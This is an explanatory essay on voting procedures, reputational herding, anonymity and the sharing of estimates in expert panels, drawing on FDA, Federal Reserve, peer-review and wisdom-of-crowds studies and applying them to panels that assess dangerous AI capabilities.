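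Nine percent is about one vote on a committee of twelve. That is seldom enough to reverse a decision, but it can easily turn an eleven-to-one vote into a unanimous one. In one set of simulations, where yes was 80 percent likely at the outset, herding raised the share of unanimous outcomes from 28.5 to 42.6 percent. Unanimity matters to whoever receives the advice. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a later study in *Management Science*, reports that the FDA has followed about 82 percent of majority recommendations and 97 percent of unanimous ones.

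That study covers 563 meetings and 1,091 voting questions from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 percent to 26 percent. With controls for the product, the question and the committee's membership, the estimated fall was smaller, from 44.5 to 32.1 percent. The study attributes most of the change instead to differences in the discussions before the votes. Members who must vote without hearing any other votes have a reason to ask their colleagues what they know, instead of waiting for their votes as they could when voting in turn.

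The transcripts fit this account. The share of questions that mentioned a voting member by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 percent, and speaking time became more equal. To measure how varied each discussion was, the researchers used software to map words by meaning, then calculated how widely the meeting's words were spread. The spread increased after the change, and meetings with a wider spread had fewer unanimous votes. The researchers estimated that more varied discussion accounted for 52.5 percent of the fall in unanimity.

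Once the researchers had allowed for this variety, they could no longer distinguish the remaining effect of the voting rule from zero. They take this as a sign that herding is an incomplete explanation, but it is weak evidence against herding. The remaining effect was −0.247 on the study's statistical scale, with a standard error of 0.230, so the plausible range includes both zero and the whole of the original effect, −0.528. Newham and Midjord's model leaves out discussion, so some of the effect it assigns to herding may come from better discussion. The researchers in both studies conclude that voting at once is better, but they disagree about why.

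If the gain came only from preventing herd votes, a panel copying the rule could vote by email without ever meeting. If half of it came from better discussion, the panel needs to meet, and members need to know before the discussion starts that they will vote all at once. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), another analysis of FDA transcripts, supports keeping the meeting. It found that deliberation made committees' decisions significantly more accurate, although changing the rules of deliberation did not always help.

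### Whether the advice improved

Fewer unanimous votes don't necessarily mean better decisions, so the Management Science study followed 215 new drugs that the committees had recommended and the FDA had approved. It looked for drugs that later left the market over safety or efficacy, and for boxed warnings, the most serious safety warnings the FDA requires on a label.

| Later event | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
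|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| New boxed warning, among drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning, among drugs approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 72 percent of drugs after the change and 67 percent before it, so they had not simply become stricter. But newer drugs have had less time to be withdrawn or given new or stronger warnings. When the researchers accounted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. The estimate for withdrawals still favoured the new rule and the estimate for stronger warnings went against it, but both were very imprecise.

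Even the significant result has another possible explanation. Going by the table's denominators, 39 percent of the drugs approved under the old rule carried a boxed warning from the start, compared with 53 percent under the new one. Better discussion may have helped committees spot the risks earlier, or the FDA, which decides what goes on the label, may have become quicker to require warnings for reasons unrelated to the voting rule. The study also could not include good drugs that the committees wrongly turned down, since most of those never reached the market.

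The study had no control group because every committee changed its rule on the same day, so anything else that changed around 2007 could be responsible for the results, including the FDA's tighter limits on conflicts of interest. The researchers repeated their main analysis on the three years either side of the switch, compared meetings that had the same chair, and separately examined committees where at least three-quarters of the members had served under both rules. Their conclusions about unanimity and discussion held up. These checks make a slow drift in membership or public attitudes a less likely cause, but they can't rule out another change that happened in the same months.

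There is therefore strong evidence that the new rule reduced unanimity. It plausibly made the advice safer too, but the one significant result supporting this is based on only 20 events.

Some differences between FDA committees and panels on dangerous capabilities suggest that the panels would benefit at least as much from voting all at once. Newham and Midjord estimate that 55 percent of temporary FDA members took account of earlier votes, compared with 38 percent of regular members, and a panel formed to assess one AI model may consist entirely of temporary members. They also found that voting in turn does the most harm when members' evidence is imprecise. An FDA committee usually has clinical trials of the drug itself, while an AI panel has to reason from harmless stand-ins for an attack.

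FDA advisers come from outside the agency and speak in public, while members of a developer's internal committee are colleagues who may find it harder to disagree because they will still work together next year. The Management Science study suggests that this could make the voting rule more useful. It also suggests that the rule may matter less in closed meetings with little at stake, where it is already easier to speak freely. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on a panel assessing AI.

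### Influence that survives a simultaneous vote

When panel members vote all at once, they can't see each other's votes, but they have still heard what others said beforehand. Broniatowski's *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined non-unanimous votes at FDA meetings on heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats had them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once.

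This result is odd under the cascade model, in which late voters join the majority. The data exclude unanimous votes, and therefore the most complete cascades, which explains part of it. Early speakers may also set the terms of the discussion, making it harder for a late speaker with a different view to persuade anyone. The study is observational and covers one panel, but it suggests that seating can affect a vote that nobody can see. Newham and Midjord found no link between voting order and traits such as education or regular membership, so it is less likely that the seating plan simply put dissenters at the end. Rotating who speaks first is an easy precaution against order effects.

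The seating study also includes simultaneous votes from before the FDA's general switch around 2007, so at least one panel had already used the new method at times. If the Management Science study counted any of those meetings as voting in turn, it may have slightly underestimated the rule's effect.

Votes on earlier questions also show panelists how their colleagues are leaning. FDA committees often vote on several questions in a day, and by the second question everyone knows who voted which way on the first. Suppose an AI panel votes on whether a model helps novices obtain a dangerous agent, then on whether it helps them produce it, and finally on whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the chair reads out each tally as it comes in, the last vote is no longer independent of the first two. The Management Science study's conclusions about unanimity held when the researchers dropped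 every question after the first, so this information doesn't explain their result, but an organiser can easily withhold it.

### When taking turns does better

Voting in turn lets members use what earlier votes reveal, which is valuable when one person knows far more than the rest. Suppose eight members of a panel are each right 60 percent of the time and the ninth, a specialist, is right 95 percent of the time. If they all vote at the same time without talking, the majority is right about 81 percent of the time. If the specialist votes first and the others follow, the panel is right 95 percent of the time. In the earlier example, a first speaker who was only slightly better than the rest made the panel worse, so the benefit depends on a large gap in accuracy and on everybody knowing who the specialist is. It is hard to know who the specialist is when assessing dangerous capabilities. In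 the wet-lab trial, the virologists looked like the specialists, but their forecasts were the furthest off.

A panel can get most of the same benefit by having the specialist explain the evidence before everyone votes at once. The other members can then judge both the specialist and the argument. They can also notice mistakes, for example if the specialist misread how long the novices had to complete a task.

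Taking turns can also help a panel whose members would mostly be wrong alone. Frey and van de Rijt's model predicts this because independent voting makes a wrong majority more likely in such a panel, while a few early correct votes can pull later voters towards the right answer. On questions that most people would get wrong alone, their online groups of 100 reached a correct majority 30 percent of the time when people could see earlier answers, compared with 9 percent when they couldn't. Online groups of 15 showed no such benefit. The experiments weren't designed to test this prediction, so they included few questions of this kind.

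Experts share some mistaken beliefs about AI, as the 2025 forecasts of virology skills showed, so questions affected by them will come up, but an organiser can't tell in advance which ones they are. Large groups that took turns still had a wrong or tied majority 70 percent of the time, even where taking turns helped them most. Finding a member with different evidence is a better remedy than hoping that the few people who are right speak first.

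The best practical argument for taking turns is that explanations can expose a mistake before everyone has voted. If the first member says she is voting no because the model refused most of the questions, a colleague can point out that the safeguards were switched on during the test. Under the FDA's current procedure, members explain their votes only after the votes are locked, which is too late to correct that ballot. A second private ballot after the explanations solves this. Frey and van de Rijt note in their review of earlier experiments that groups do even better when people can revise their votes after an initial independent one, so the independent vote only has to come first.

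### Running the vote

The chair should announce at the start of the meeting that the vote will be blind, so that members can prepare for it. During the discussion, members should describe evidence and question one another but keep their verdicts to themselves. The Management Science study sums up the principle as "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". Members' leanings will show anyway, so they should also write down a first-round estimate before the discussion begins.

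Each member then fills in a form with a probability for every question and a yes or no on the threshold. The organiser shows no results until all the forms are in. A show of hands, which the FDA used at 23 of the meetings after the 2007 change, isn't good enough because people can look around before raising theirs. Typing answers into the chat on a video call has the same problem, since slower typists can see earlier answers before sending their own. A private message to the organiser or an online form avoids this and takes no longer.

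Once the forms are in, the organiser can show the tally and ask for explanations, starting with members whose answers were far from the rest. If someone has corrected a fact or brought up new evidence, the panel votes again in private. The record should keep both ballots and the reason for each change. For example, a panel might move from 6–3 to 9–0 because it learned that a test had been run with the safeguards on. If nobody can give a reason for the change, the first ballot is the better guide to how far the members' own evidence agreed.

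## Reducing the pull of rank and reputation

A simultaneous ballot stops members from copying votes they have heard, but they may still worry about how their own votes will look to whoever reads the ballot. A junior biologist may believe that a model has crossed the threshold and still write "no", because she expects better-known colleagues to write "no" and doesn't want to look like the one who misread the evidence. Agreeing with others against one's own evidence in order to look competent is called reputational herding. Unlike a later voter in an information cascade, who sincerely concludes that the others are probably right, an expert who herds for reputation may still believe her own evidence while reporting something else.

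*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) retells a case from the psychologist Irving Janis. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had objections to the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He hesitated to raise them in White House meetings because he feared it would look presumptuous for a college professor to challenge the heads of major government institutions.

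### Why dissent looks like a lack of ability

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who care what the labour market thinks of their ability. It shows that it can be rational for such a manager to ignore what they privately know and copy another manager's investment. The model assumes that able managers tend to see the same thing, while less able managers' judgments scatter.

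Suppose two experts say in turn whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. Each has an even chance of being skilled, and nobody, including the experts, knows who is. Skilled experts all read the evidence the same way, while the others pick an answer at random, with even odds. Of eight such pairs, two will typically have two skilled experts, who agree. Half of the other six pairs also agree, so five pairs agree and three disagree. The second expert is skilled in three of the five pairs that agree (60 percent) but in only one of the three that disagree (33 percent).

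An expert whose evidence points to "no" after a colleague has said "yes" therefore looks better if she says "yes" too. An audience that understands her motive will learn nothing from her agreement and will still put the chance that she is able at 50 percent. That is higher than the 33 percent it would assign if she said "no", so she has no reason to report what her evidence shows.

If the truth comes out later, her reputation also depends on whether she was right. Suppose able experts are right 80 percent of the time and are all wrong together when the evidence is misleading. An audience that takes both reports at face value would judge the second expert as follows.

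| How her report turned out | Chance that she is able |
|---|---|
| Right, and so was the first expert | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, and so was the first expert | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

If the second expert agrees with the first and both are wrong, her reputation suffers little, because the same evidence could have misled two able people. With these numbers, dissent improves her expected reputation only if she is at least 88 percent sure that the first expert is wrong. If she cared only about the right answer, she would dissent whenever she was more than 50 percent sure. If nobody ever learns the truth, dissent damages her reputation however sure she is. Panels on dangerous capabilities are close to that situation, since it may take years for events to show who was right.

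Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that experts can herd to protect their reputations even if able people don't tend to make the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein had thought such shared mistakes were necessary, but this is true only in a special case. If a panel already leans towards "yes", an expert with weak evidence for "no" has reason to think that her evidence is wrong and that reporting it would make her look bad. Shared mistakes strengthen the pull towards agreeing with the panel.

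They also describe an exception in which experts who know they are able can gain by standing out, and some less able experts then contradict the previous speaker to appear able. A lone dissenter may therefore be showing off, which is one more reason to ask for the evidence behind an unusual estimate.

### Why juniors should not always speak first

Letting the most junior member speak first is an old remedy for deference. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, tested it in a model where experts of different accuracy speak in turn and each wants to look well informed. When the most accurate expert speaks first, the others follow, as in a cascade, instead of revealing their own evidence. This is harmless only when the first expert's evidence would outweigh everyone else's combined. Starting with the least accurate expert often works better, but the paper gives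 an example with four experts in which it fails.

| Expert | How often right | Evidence points to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | Yes |
| B | 64.3% | Yes |
| C | 73.5% | Yes |
| D | 83.3% | No |

Taken together, this evidence favours "yes" by odds of 5 to 3. If the experts speak in the order A, B, C, D, the first two say "yes" and bring the odds to 3 to 1. C's evidence is worth only about 2.8 to 1, so she would say "yes" whichever way it pointed, and the listeners learn nothing from her answer. D's evidence favours "no" by 5 to 1, which outweighs the 3 to 1, so he says "no" and the panel wrongly settles on that answer.

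If D speaks before C, the odds after his "no" are 5 to 3 against "yes". C's evidence is strong enough to change the answer, so the others believe her when she says "yes", and the panel reaches the right answer. This suggests starting with the juniors but postponing anyone who would only echo the previous speakers. But with five experts of similar accuracy, no order is safe, because once two have agreed, no remaining speaker is accurate enough to contradict them credibly.

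To use any of this, an organiser would need to know how accurate each member is, and job titles are a poor guide, as the virologists' forecasts of the wet-lab trial showed. Written first-round estimates avoid most of the problem. When members explain those estimates aloud, having junior members speak first is still a reasonable default, because it at least keeps the most senior person from setting a position for others to follow.

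### Committees that close ranks

Reputation can affect what a committee reports even without a speaking order. In Visser and Swank's model, members exchange their information simultaneously and vote simultaneously, and outsiders see only the decision. Able members would have agreed, so open disagreement suggests that at least one member isn't able. All members therefore gain from a united front, including those who lost the argument. Visser and Swank quote a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve's board: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public."

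Concern for reputation can also bias the decision. If a committee launches a risky project only when everyone's evidence supports it, outsiders can infer from a launch that the members agreed. Members may then launch the project despite mixed evidence, to look competent. By the same logic, an AI assessment panel may lean towards whichever decision requires unanimity, whether that is declaring a threshold crossed or clearing a model. Applying the committee model to AI in this way is an inference, and the laboratory test of that model gives reason for caution about it.

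Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, ran that test with 282 people, mostly economics and business students. Some formed two-person committees that had to accept or reject a risky project. Each member received a hint that had a two-thirds chance of being fully reliable and was otherwise worthless, but members did not know which kind they had. Four evaluators, who were not told whether the project was good, then judged how likely each member was to have received a reliable hint. In some sessions members earned more when evaluators rated them highly, and in some members could tell the evaluators how confident they were.

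When evaluators' ratings affected members' pay, 71 percent of the statements that evaluators saw were "very confident", compared with 28 percent when the ratings didn't affect pay. Expressions of doubt fell from 8 to 3 percent. Evaluators discounted the confidence somewhat, but they still rated a "very confident" member about 22 points higher out of 100 than a doubtful one. The ratings were also almost 80 percent less informative about who had received reliable hints when they affected pay.

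Committees with conflicting hints accepted the project about as often whether or not ratings affected their pay, which contradicts the theory. Members misreported their hints to each other in less than 1 percent of cases. So in this experiment, the wish to look able mainly distorted what committees told outsiders. Specialists on a real panel may be less honest with each other, because the pairs in the experiment had no senior members, no careers at stake, and no partner judging their ability. A panel's public statement of confidence is poor evidence of how sure its members are, and the people who commission a panel make this worse if they treat confidence as a sign of competence.

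### When the central bankers' transcripts became public

Public attribution may suppress dissent, but it also gives people a reason to prepare. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that the public could read transcripts of their meetings after about five years.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software that sorts speech into topics to compare the discussions before and after the change. Because other things also changed over those years, they compared the shifts among members who, in theory, had more reputation at stake with the shifts among those who had less. They found evidence of both better preparation and more conformity. To weigh the two, they measured how much each member influenced what colleagues talked about next. The members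 who reacted most to the new openness became more influential, so Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

Influence on the conversation is an indirect measure of quality, though, since a member can steer a discussion towards the wrong topic. The study also relies on transcripts, which leave out anything members settled beforehand. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) use the same committee to argue that experts who must publish verbatim transcripts will hold pre-meetings out of public view. Consistent with this, members of the Federal Reserve's board cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them after 1993. Other causes could have contributed, but a panel that publishes a full transcript should expect some of the real argument to move to private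 meetings.

### Hiding reviewers' names from each other

A panel can hide its members' names from each other without hiding them from everyone. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this at UAI 2022, a conference on artificial intelligence, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*. They randomly assigned papers and reviewers to two groups. Reviewers in both groups wrote independent reviews, then discussed each paper in a typed forum, but only one group could see fellow reviewers' names. After withdrawals, the trial covered 632 papers, with 289 reviewers in each group.

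| | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per reviewer on each paper | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Posts by junior reviewers | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Posts by senior reviewers | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Final decision closest to a senior reviewer's first score | 40% | 50% |
| Final decision closest to a junior reviewer's first score | 29% | 25% |
| Average politeness, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.71 |

(The figures on decisions cover papers with both senior and junior reviewers, and leave out ties between the two. A language model scored the politeness.)

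Hiding names reduced the weight of seniority (p = 0.04). By chance, the group with visible names had slightly more of the senior reviewers, which may explain a small part of this effect. The difference in posts between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It came almost entirely from senior reviewers, which is odd if visible names mainly silence juniors. Perhaps senior reviewers feel less need to argue when they can rely on their names.

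The trial measured influence, not accuracy, so the senior reviewers may have been right more often. If they were, hiding names removed a useful clue about whom to believe. Reviewers stayed active and polite when their peers couldn't identify them, but the meta-reviewers, who oversaw each discussion, could see every name in both groups. The trial therefore doesn't show that people work as hard when nobody knows who they are.

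In the accompanying survey, 12 of 167 respondents said they had encountered dishonest behaviour made possible by visible names, though only one had encountered it at UAI 2022. Only about a fifth of those invited answered the survey, so the share may not be typical. Some respondents described cases where authors had learned reviewers' identities. A similar leak from an AI panel could tell a developer which member was holding out. A later summary, *Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*, calls the trial's differences "small but significant" and reports that computer science conferences have since leaned towards anonymity.

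### Whose opinion AI panelists care about

The record on AI panels documents some motives for reputational herding, such as METR's need to keep its access to companies, but not their effects. No experiment seems to have tested whether such motives change what AI experts report, so the rest of this argument is inference from other fields.

The field is small, and a panelist may later want a job, a contract or access to a model from someone who reads the verdict. This could lower the risk estimate of a biologist who hopes to consult for a developer, or raise that of a researcher whose funders and readers value warnings. Both may find it hard to revise their estimates in public, because doing so would mean admitting that the first ones were wrong.

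Blame could also bias experts towards caution. In *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2014) describe how, after the blood-pressure drug Posicor was linked to more than 140 deaths, newspapers singled out the drug committee members who had voted for it. The researchers show mathematically that even a small penalty for having backed a bad approval can make a large enough committee reject almost everything, if the members' combined evidence could still be wrong. One vote rarely decides the outcome on a large committee, so each member can vote defensively with little effect on the result. In their data on drug committees, each additional member was associated with a 1.3 percent lower chance that any given member voted for approval. This is weak evidence of defensive voting, because the agency may convene larger committees for more doubtful drugs.

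An expert who helped clear a model that someone later used in an attack might face similar treatment. A false alarm is harder to expose, because the safeguards it prompted might be the reason no harm occurred. But a developer's staff also answer to colleagues who want to release the model, so they may find a false alarm more embarrassing than a missed danger. An organiser should therefore consider whose approval each member depends on.

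### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it helps with | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Names hidden from fellow members | Members weigh the argument instead of the rank of the person making it | They lose a clue to expertise, and may guess the names anyway |
| Votes published without names | Outsiders can't single out a dissenter | Outsiders can't connect votes with financial ties or past accuracy |
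| Full attribution | Members have a reason to prepare and to defend their estimates | Members may conform, or settle disagreements beforehand |
| Juniors first | The senior member doesn't set the line | Early agreement among juniors can hide better evidence |
| An assigned critic | Someone can object without looking incompetent | Colleagues may discount objections they know to be an assignment |

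Hiding names is harder on a panel of eight than at a conference with hundreds of reviewers. If only one member works with plant diseases, a comment about crop fungi identifies her. The organiser can paraphrase comments before passing them on, although this takes time and may lose detail. The organiser can also ask members afterwards to guess who wrote what, to check whether the names stayed hidden. Some respondents at UAI pointed out that well-known researchers reveal who they are in anonymous discussions to gain influence, so the panel needs a rule against members identifying themselves.

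Publishing votes without names protects individuals, but the panel as a whole still has a reason to hide disagreement. A unanimous result also reveals how everyone voted. The organiser should promise in advance to publish all first-round estimates, however far apart they are, so that members can't hide their differences later. Withholding names also deprives outsiders of useful information. Researchers could compare drug advisers' votes with their financial ties only because they knew who had cast each vote. A panel can provide some of this information by reporting estimates separately for members with and without financial ties, provided each group is large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

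Ottaviani and Sørensen mention that most of Janis's remedies, including assigning a devil's advocate, would work in their model, but they don't test this. In the example of the two experts, the audience's rating of a critic who was told to disagree should stay at 50 percent instead of falling to 33. But the audience then can't learn what the critic believes from the objections. The organiser should therefore collect the critic's own estimate before assigning the role, and rotate the role so that nobody becomes known as the panel's pessimist.

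The easiest way to manage the conflict between anonymity and attribution is to give different people different information. Members fear the reactions of colleagues, employers and the public, but any reader who knows their name and checks their reasoning can give them a reason to do the work. The best starting point for an AI panel is therefore the UAI arrangement, in which only the organisers see names. The organiser can require written reasons with every estimate, return careless ones, and make part of the fee depend on complete work. The organiser can also publish a list of members and their ties, and a separate list of estimates and reasons without names.

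The organiser should also include a few questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether a model will pass a named test by March, and score each member on them. In the two-expert example, dissent could improve an expert's reputation only when the correct answer became known. Short-term questions give members who are sure of an unpopular answer a way to prove themselves, though good scores may be weak evidence of their judgment about a biological attack.

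When only the organiser knows the members' names, it has a good deal of power over them. If the organiser is the developer's own safety team, a member who hopes to work there still has a reason to give judgments the team will like. In that case, an outside organiser should hold the names, and the contract should bar the developer from asking for them.

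## Deciding whether members should see each other's estimates

Hiding names makes it easier to disagree, but the organiser still has to decide whether to combine the first-round estimates and stop, or show them to the panel and ask everyone to estimate again. Experiments on showing members the estimates seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers use two different measures. These are individual accuracy, meaning how close members' own estimates are to the truth, and group accuracy, meaning how close the panel's combined estimate is.

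When members move towards one another without changing the panel's average, their own estimates get closer to the truth on average, but the panel's answer is exactly as wrong as before. This follows from the formula for the average's squared error.

### The experiment behind the case for isolation

The best-known evidence against sharing estimates comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 sessions of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. They saw no one else's answers on two of the questions, the average from the previous round on two, and everyone's answers from all earlier rounds on the other two. They earned money for coming within 40 percent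 of the truth, and more for coming closer, but nothing for agreeing with each other.

Lorenz and colleagues reported that when students saw other answers, their estimates converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this with a score that was, in effect, the number of the 12 estimates below the truth or the number above it, whichever was smaller. The score runs from 0, when the truth lies outside the group's range, to 6, when it lies in the middle of the group. It was about one point lower when students could see other answers. Students also grew more confident, although the group had become no more accurate.

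The second effect matters most to whoever commissions a panel, because it makes the truth more likely to lie outside the range of estimates they plan for.

Group error fell slightly when students exchanged estimates, though, especially when they saw only the average. The paper reports this in a footnote, but its title and later papers' descriptions of it imply that exchange made the estimates worse. Most people guessed too low, and a few guessed enormously high. On the murder question, the true figure was 198, the median first estimate was 170, and the ordinary average was 838. The researchers therefore judged groups by the geometric mean (multiply the n estimates together and take the nth root), which a few huge guesses distort much less. On this question it was 174. But the feedback showed the ordinary average, so students who had started somewhat too low saw a high number and moved up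 towards the truth, which reduced the group's error.

The same feedback would have pulled the group away from the truth if the typical guess had been slightly too high. In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) simulated 100 people who drift towards the group's average while holding on to their first estimates. Exchange helped almost regardless of how strongly people influenced one another when the typical estimate started far below the truth, but hurt when it started slightly above. When it started slightly below, weak influence helped but strong influence pushed the group past the truth. They concluded that the question of whether social influence is good or bad overall is "ill-defined". Their model reproduces the pattern in the Zurich experiment, but they didn't reanalyse its data, so the starting position could have produced the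 result but isn't proven to have done so.

*Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (Farrell, 2011) reanalyzed the data and found that the students' own estimates became more accurate. This had to be true because the variance fell and the group's error didn't rise. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) replied with a warning about "collective tunnel vision". A student who had to act on her own number benefited from seeing the others' estimates, but an outsider relying on the group gained little and saw agreement that meant less than it seemed to.

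Individual gains like these are common and come quickly. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. The median error fell from 11.9 points to 10.0 after the first exchange, but only to 9.8 after the second.

### Seeing the numbers before answering

The students in Zurich recorded their own estimates before seeing anyone else's, but the damage is easier to find when people see other answers before giving their own.

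In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020), Da and Huang studied Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. The more users looked at others' forecasts, the less weight they put on their own information. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the site's consensus became less accurate because it left out some of their private information. Users who look at more forecasts may differ from the rest in other ways, so Da and Huang also worked with the site to run experiments that restricted what randomly selected users could see. These confirmed the result, and Estimize later switched to hiding forecasts until users had entered their own. This is the strongest evidence for hiding estimates at the start, because the forecasters had real private information and were predicting real outcomes.

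*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) reports a much broader test, with about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. Some people answered without seeing anyone else's answers. Others saw the three latest answers, three answers from the most confident people so far, or the crowd's running consensus. The researchers took the median answer as the crowd's estimate on numerical questions and the most popular answer on multiple-choice ones.

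| Shown before answering | Crowd's average error on numerical questions | Multiple-choice questions the crowd got right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 72% |
| Three latest answers | 17% | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 16% | 71% |
| Running consensus | 19% | 67% |

Simoiu and colleagues conclude that showing people the consensus made crowds worse. It clearly did on multiple-choice questions. On numerical questions, they base the conclusion on the crowd's rank, which is the share of solo respondents it beat on each question. The rank fell from 66 to 63 percent, but their table shows that the crowd's average error also fell. Perhaps seeing the running median made crowds slightly less accurate on many questions but prevented a few huge misses. If so, an organiser who fears one very large mistake might prefer to show the consensus.

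Their data also suggest how showing the consensus did harm. The first three people to answer a question saw nothing about other people's answers, so chance determined whether the question started well or badly. After a bad start, crowds that saw the running consensus did not recover, while crowds that saw three individual answers did. A few early answers influenced all the later ones, as when people vote in turn.

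### Who moves and who dominates

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that sharing estimates after a private first round can make the group's average more accurate, as well as individual members' estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online for questions such as how many sweets a jar held, and put most of them in groups of 40. Participants first estimated alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own. In 13 groups everyone had the same number of connections, while in another 13 one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else, so most people's feedback depended heavily on that person. A control group revised without feedback.

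In the equal groups, the typical individual's error fell by 23 percent and the error of the group's average fell by 10 percent. The control group's average did not improve. In the groups with a central person, the average's error fell by 43 percent when that person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it was on the other side.

The equal groups improved because people who were initially more accurate changed their answers less. If the group's final average is a mixture of everyone's first estimates, a person who keeps her estimate has more influence on it, since others move towards her. Groups in which accurate people held firm more strongly also improved more. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes to exploit this by looking at which members resist influence. The idea depends on people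 holding firm because they know something, but as the previous section described, experts may also hold firm because changing their minds in public would be embarrassing.

The improvement has not proved reliable. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, tested 4,000 people in groups of 20 on ten questions, such as what a Van Gogh drawing sold for at auction. Half the groups talked in a chatroom for three minutes, while members of the other half saw only each other's estimates. The average estimate improved in 54 percent of the groups that talked and 45 percent of those that only exchanged estimates. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 50 percent. Groups still tended to improve when their accurate members stuck to their estimates, but in this experiment those members often didn't.

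The results made more sense once the researchers separated groups by where members had started relative to the group's average.

| Share of groups whose average improved | Most members on the truth's side of the average | Most members on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| After discussion | 69% | 40% |
| After exchanging numbers only | 49% | 44% |

Becker and colleagues attribute the result in the first row to dominance, meaning that a few people do most of the talking in an open discussion and the group drifts towards their estimates. Groups were significantly more likely to improve when their most talkative member had started on the truth's side, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. If anyone may end up dominating, the chance that the group moves towards the truth is roughly the share of members who started on the truth's side. Earlier data from *The power of social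 influence on estimation accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2015) show the same split, with discussion improving 66 percent of averages in the favourable case and 36 percent in the unfavourable one. Most direct comparisons between discussing and exchanging numbers were too uncertain to show which was better in either case.

### One exchange, two results

Suppose two panels of five experts each estimate how much a model raises novices' chance of completing a laboratory task. The panels assess different tasks but give the same first estimates: 5, 10, 10, 15 and 60 percentage points, an average of 20. The true figure is 12 for the first panel's task and 30 for the second's, so the first panel's average is 8 points too high and the second's is 10 points too low.

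Each panel then holds a discussion in which nobody offers new facts, and everyone moves their estimate a fifth of the way towards the estimate of whoever talks most.

| First estimate of the most talkative member | New average | First panel's error (was 8) | Second panel's error (was 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 15 | 19 | 7 | 11 |
| 60 | 28 | 16 | 2 |

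In four of the five cases, the discussion helps the first panel and harms the second, which is the pattern Becker and colleagues found. The members and the conversation are the same in both panels. The only difference is whether the truth lies above or below the panel's average, and nobody in the room knows which.

But counting how often a panel improves leaves out how much. Averaged over the five cases, the first panel's error is still 8 and the second's still 10. The average squared error rises in both, from 64 to 80.4 and from 100 to 116.4. This holds in general. If every member is equally likely to dominate, and the panel moves a fraction w of the way towards that member, then

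expected squared error afterwards = squared error before + w² × variance of the first estimates.

Here that adds 0.04 × 410, or 16.4. Across the possible cases, discussion moves the group's average up as much as down, so on balance it only adds noise. The first panel usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, which doesn't suit people trying to avoid a disastrous mistake. An exchange can beat the first-round average by this measure only if the more accurate members have more influence or members tell each other something new.

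Even when only the least accurate member moves toward the others, a panel's average can become less accurate. In both panels, the member who answered 60 is furthest from the truth. If she alone moves, to 40, both averages fall to 16. The first panel's error falls from 8 to 4, but the second's rises from 10 to 14 because her overestimate had been offsetting four underestimates.

### Reading the spread of first estimates

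An organiser can't check beforehand which side of the average the truth is on. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) looked for something an organiser could see beforehand. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including the one in Zurich and the 2017 one, and classified each question by the distribution of its first estimates. Groups that had exchanged views ended up with larger errors than groups that hadn't when these estimates formed a roughly symmetrical bell, but smaller errors when most estimates were low and a few were very high.

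The effect of centralisation, meaning how far influence is concentrated in a few people, depends on how good the group's plain average already is. This qualifies the view in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) that centralisation is the key network property. A dominant person does harm when the average is already good, but when a few wild guesses have distorted it, almost any ordinary member who pulls the group towards her own estimate will improve it.

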